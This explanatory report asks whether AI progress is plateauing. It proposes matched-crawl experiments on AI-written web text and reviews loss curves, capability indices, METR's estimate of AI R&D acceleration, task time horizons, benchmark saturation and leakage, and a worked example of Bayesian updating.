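### Matched models on old and new crawls

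Hugging Face and, later, Thomas and colleagues compared crawls of different dates, but they could not separate the effect of AI text from the effects of everything else that had changed on the web. A more direct test would use four corpora of equal size, two from a crawl made before ChatGPT and two from a 2026 crawl. In each pair, one corpus would be unfiltered and the other would leave out pages that a detector flags as AI-written. Researchers would train the same model on each corpus with the same computing power, and repeat every run several times to measure random variation.

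Filtering the old crawl may look pointless, since it has almost no AI text, but it shows how much harm the filter does by removing human pages. Suppose the models had these losses on new human text (the numbers are invented):

| Crawl | All pages | Without flagged pages | Effect of filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before ChatGPT | 2.60 | 2.61 | +0.01 |
| 2026 | 2.66 | 2.63 | −0.03 |

Filtering by itself makes a model 0.01 worse, so removing AI text improved the 2026 model by about 0.04. The filtered 2026 model is still 0.02 worse than the filtered older one. That difference could come from AI text the detector missed or from changes unrelated to AI.

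The test text has to be new, and people must certainly have written it. Researchers could pay people to write it under supervision after both crawls had ended. Some of it should cover subjects that existed before 2022, because a model trained on the 2026 crawl has an advantage on recent events whether people or AI wrote the pages.

Average loss alone can miss a decline on rare items. Schaeffer and colleagues distinguish it from tail risk, which is the average loss on those items only. If rare items make up 1% of the tokens and a model halves the probability it gives each of them, the loss on those items rises by 0.69 but the overall loss rises by only 0.007. The test therefore needs questions about rare facts, each of which human-written pages mention about equally often in both crawls.

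To measure diversity, researchers could give each model the same prompts thousands of times and compare the meanings of the answers, as Dolezal and colleagues did with web pages. They also found that AI pages scored about twice as high on positive sentiment as other pages (0.70 against 0.34). A model trained on unfiltered recent pages might therefore sound more cheerful. That would be evidence that AI text had influenced the model, but not that the model had become less capable.

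An experiment with a small corpus may not reveal a ceiling. Suppose the loss on clean text is 2.00 + 0.40/*D*^0.3 and the loss on a mixture with AI text is 2.05 + 0.35/*D*^0.3, where *D* is the number of tokens in units of 10 billion. With 10 billion tokens, both losses are 2.40. With a trillion, they are 2.10 and 2.14, and the gap approaches 0.05 as the corpus grows. Researchers would need at least three corpus sizes to see whether the curves separate.

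A basic version of the experiment is affordable. Training a model with 7 billion parameters on 140 billion tokens takes about 6 × 10²¹ operations. On processors that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and cost $3 an hour, that comes to roughly $12,000, so five runs on each of the four corpora would cost about $245,000. Each trillion-token run would cost several times as much as one of these runs.

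### How to read the result

The case for a ceiling caused by AI text would become much stronger if the unfiltered 2026 crawl produced worse models, filtering repaired most of the damage, and the gap widened with larger corpora and later crawls. If all four corpora produced equally good models, AI text at its 2026 level would not be doing measurable harm. The other three explanations all predict that result, so it would not help choose between them.

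If the 2026 crawl were worse even after filtering, the cause would be unclear. Sites with good human writing may have blocked the crawler, Common Crawl may have visited different sites, or people may have written more spam. The detector could also have missed AI text that had been run through a humanizer.

AI text is most common on poorly connected commercial sites, so removing it also removes many weak sites. The filter could therefore improve a model even if AI authorship did no harm. Filtering the old crawl doesn't correct for this, because the detector would flag few of its pages. To control for it, researchers could add a fifth corpus that leaves out the same number of human-written pages from similar sites.

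Even a clear negative result would apply only to the web as a source of training data. One would have to look at the models that companies actually build to learn whether AI as a whole was slowing down.

### What the companies' own loss curves show

In November 2026, OpenAI released figures that bear directly on a pretraining ceiling. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), proposes that developers use perplexity as a shared measure of progress and reports OpenAI's results since GPT-3.5. OpenAI measures perplexity on a fixed set of code from its own codebase, which it keeps out of training.

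*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that average loss per token fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026. The annual decline in perplexity therefore rose from about 2% to about 14%. The analysis comes from METR, a research group that evaluates AI models.

Raschka (2026) argues in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that the data confirm pretraining still has room to improve. That seems right for code, because a ceiling would flatten the curve, and this one became seven times steeper.

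It is weaker evidence about other kinds of knowledge. Raschka says some gains may come from tuning the amount of code in the training data, and a model that sees more code will predict code better without knowing more history or medicine. He would also like to see the loss plotted against computing power. If OpenAI greatly increased its spending on training, the loss could fall faster each year even if each operation reduced it less.

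Anthropic's loss has also been falling, according to Kaplan's December 2026 post. But Kaplan warns that pretraining loss leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. A Japanese summary of the post, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), gives examples. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but also a lower score (137 against 149). So capability could keep rising for some time even if the loss curve flattened.

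### Capability indices

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The highest score rose by about 6 points a year until September 2024 and has risen by 14 points a year since. The change coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer.

As of September 1, 2026, the highest score in the data was still 162.5, for Claude Fable 5, released in June. The trend line had reached 165 by the end of August. This gap doesn't yet show a slowdown, because Epoch AI's 90% range for a new record at that date was 162 to 171.

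Short stretches of the index can support almost any conclusion about the trend. The record rose at a rate of 26 points a year between early February and late April 2026, but it didn't rise at all between June 9 and September 1. A straight line fits the data well over two years.

The same line predicts a new record of about 170 at the end of 2026, with a range of 166 to 176. A record well below 166 would suggest that progress had slowed, and one above 176 would suggest that it had sped up again. The September data do not include the strongest models of the autumn, such as Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2.

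On a rival index by the testing company Artificial Analysis, a single step can be large. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) put that model nine points above its predecessor, Gemini 4 Argon. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had overtaken a further Google model, Gemini 4 Neon. Competition at the top is close, but the gap between two models is weak evidence of the pace over several years.

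Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether progress had accelerated by fitting eight kinds of curve to older results and checking how well each predicted later ones. On three of four measures, a pair of straight lines fit best, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as earlier ones. Several curves that keep getting steeper did nearly as well, so the data cannot rule out continuing acceleration. The fourth measure, WeirdML, a set of unusual programming tasks that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no change in pace.

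### Has Anthropic sped up?

The best evidence for a second increase in pace comes from Anthropic, where METR staff spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026. Using Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, they estimated that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR tentatively guesses that AI assistance caused about 80% of the current speed-up.

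*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. Epoch AI's public scores suggest this is partly because Anthropic was catching up. Anthropic's best score rose by about 13 points a year between February 2024 and September 2025, and by about 22 a year from then until June 2026. The overall record rose by about 15 and then 18 points a year over roughly the same periods. These rates depend on the start and end dates chosen, and each score is uncertain by about three points either way.

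Outsiders can't check much of the case. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The estimate also covers mainly well-specified tasks. At about the same time, Google DeepMind found no significant overall speed-up in its own research.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, draws the stronger conclusion that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. METR did find no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. But a doubled pace is consistent with both the first year of an explosion and a single large gain from coding agents. A second doubling, on roughly the same hardware, would be much harder to explain as a one-off gain.

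Markets also provide evidence that doesn't depend on benchmarks. If software improves much faster than the supply of chips grows, each chip can do more valuable work and its rental price should rise. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd finds that computing prices might be trending up. Revenue at the leading companies also seemed to be accelerating, but this came from Anthropic's growth, which could slow now that the company has caught up with OpenAI. Both signs are ambiguous, since people may just be using existing models more.

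### Longer tasks, paid projects and forecasts

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon. METR times how long skilled people take to complete each task, then fits a curve to an AI agent's success rate as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. GPT-5's success rate varied widely among tasks near that length. Of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third.

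From 2019 to 2025, the longest horizon doubled about every seven months. A constant doubling time means steady progress on this measure, so acceleration would show up as a doubling time that keeps getting shorter.

The measure stopped being reliable for the best models just as that question became urgent. In May 2026, METR warned that its tasks could not support estimates above 16 hours. METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. From 16 hours, the measure would reach 52 hours after a year if it doubled every seven months, or 128 hours if it doubled every four. Without enough tasks that take people a week or more, METR cannot distinguish these rates.

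The Remote Labor Index uses freelance projects that clients paid for, and measures how often an AI agent's work is at least as good as a professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) introduced the benchmark and reported 2.5% for the best agent. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The rise counts against a plateau near the 2025 level, and against the idea that models improve only where a program can mark the answer.

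Forecasting contests test judgement about events that have not happened yet, so nobody can leak the answers. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, December 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on questions from May to August 2026. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. In spring 2025, the gap had been about 20 points. AI systems also took the top two places in September's Metaculus Cup, AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026).

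Some events are unpredictable, however, so forecasting scores will eventually converge near the best that the available information allows. A plateau there would not be evidence that AI text had damaged the models.

### Why a steady score need not mean steady progress

A percentage score distorts progress near both ends. In the mathematics index that Epoch AI built for its April report, a model of ability θ answers a question of difficulty *b* correctly with probability

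1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(θ − *b*))),

where *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Suppose all the Remote Labor Index projects were equally hard and ability rose by the same amount every six and a half months. A curve through the two actual scores would look like this:

| Date | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 (actual) | 2.5% | |
| Spring 2026 | 12% | 9 points |
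| November 2026 (actual) | 41% | 30 points |
| Mid-2027 | 79% | 37 points |
| Late 2027 | 95% | 16 points |

The scores alone would look like an explosion followed by a ceiling, even though ability rose steadily. This saturation is one reason researchers combine easy and hard tests in an index.

Leaked test questions cause the opposite error by making a model appear to improve when it hasn't. Suppose a model correctly answers 60% of the questions it hasn't seen and all of the questions it saw during training. If it has seen 10% of a test, it scores 64%. If the leaked share grows to 30% the next year, the score rises to 72% without any gain in ability. Weights & Biases says this problem is why OpenAI moved from public benchmarks to private code for GPT-4.5.

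Developers can also train a model towards a test without seeing its questions, by using very similar ones. Reed cites Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The best protection is a private test written after training ends, but it has to stay private, and each new version has to be as hard as the last.

### The ceiling that would be hardest to see

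Most of the available measures come from fields where results can be checked quickly. Epoch AI notes that the three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where developers can easily train models on automatic rewards. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, though the horizons differ greatly. It also found that agents perform substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole than when an automatic test scores it.

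Suppose progress stopped in law, history and management but continued in mathematics and programming. An index that weighted 37 benchmarks equally would still rise at 81% of its former speed if the 7 in the stalled fields went flat and the other 30 kept rising as before. Companies would keep announcing records, and many users would notice only that the newest model gave no better legal advice than the last one.

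A general index can also obscure how well models learn from experience. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced a test in which models play a complex board game repeatedly, and the results suggest that they struggle to improve with practice. The outcome of a game is easy to check, so slow feedback doesn't explain the difficulty. Rapid improvement on such tests would support Forethought's expectation that AI will learn new jobs from about as much experience as a person needs. Years of failure alongside rising scores in mathematics would count against it.

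In fields where work can't be checked quickly, researchers could look for a plateau by having experts compare work by old and new models without knowing which is which. With about 400 comparisons, researchers could estimate how often experts prefer the new model's work, to within five percentage points. The same experts should also rejudge some pairs from earlier years, in case their standards have changed. Even then, they might prefer smoother prose over better reasoning. It would be more convincing to track the results of decisions, such as which hires stayed or which policies worked, but that could take years.

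### An example of updating

No single result will settle the question, but Bayes' theorem shows how much each one should change an opinion. Each explanation's new probability is its old probability times the probability of the observed result if that explanation is true, rescaled so that the new probabilities add up to 100%. The numbers here are illustrative.

Suppose someone initially gives a 10% chance to the explanation that AI text is causing a ceiling. The matched-crawl test then shows that models trained on recent unfiltered pages are worse, mainly on rare facts, and that the gap widens with larger corpora. This result is likely if AI text is causing a ceiling, but it could also occur under the other explanations, because AI text might do some harm without limiting overall progress.

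| Explanation | Before the test | Chance of this result | Product | After the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling caused by AI text | 10% | 70% | 7.0% | 34% |
| Slowdown from another cause | 30% | 15% | 4.5% | 22% |
| Steady progress | 40% | 15% | 6.0% | 29% |
| Acceleration | 20% | 15% | 3.0% | 15% |

The odds of the ceiling started at 1 to 9. The result is about 4.7 times (70/15) as likely under the ceiling as under the alternatives, so the odds become about 1 to 1.9. Even a striking result in the most direct test would therefore leave the ceiling less likely than not.

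Now suppose that a broad capability index stays on its straight line for another year, and that the chances of this under the four explanations, in the table's order, are 20%, 10%, 70% and 30%. The probabilities of the explanations then become 20%, 6%, 60% and 13%. The person would now think that AI text probably harms models but that developers are finding ways around it.

The second step assumes that those chances already account for the first result. Treating related evidence as independent would make the person too confident. Two indices that share many benchmarks, for example, should count for little more than one.
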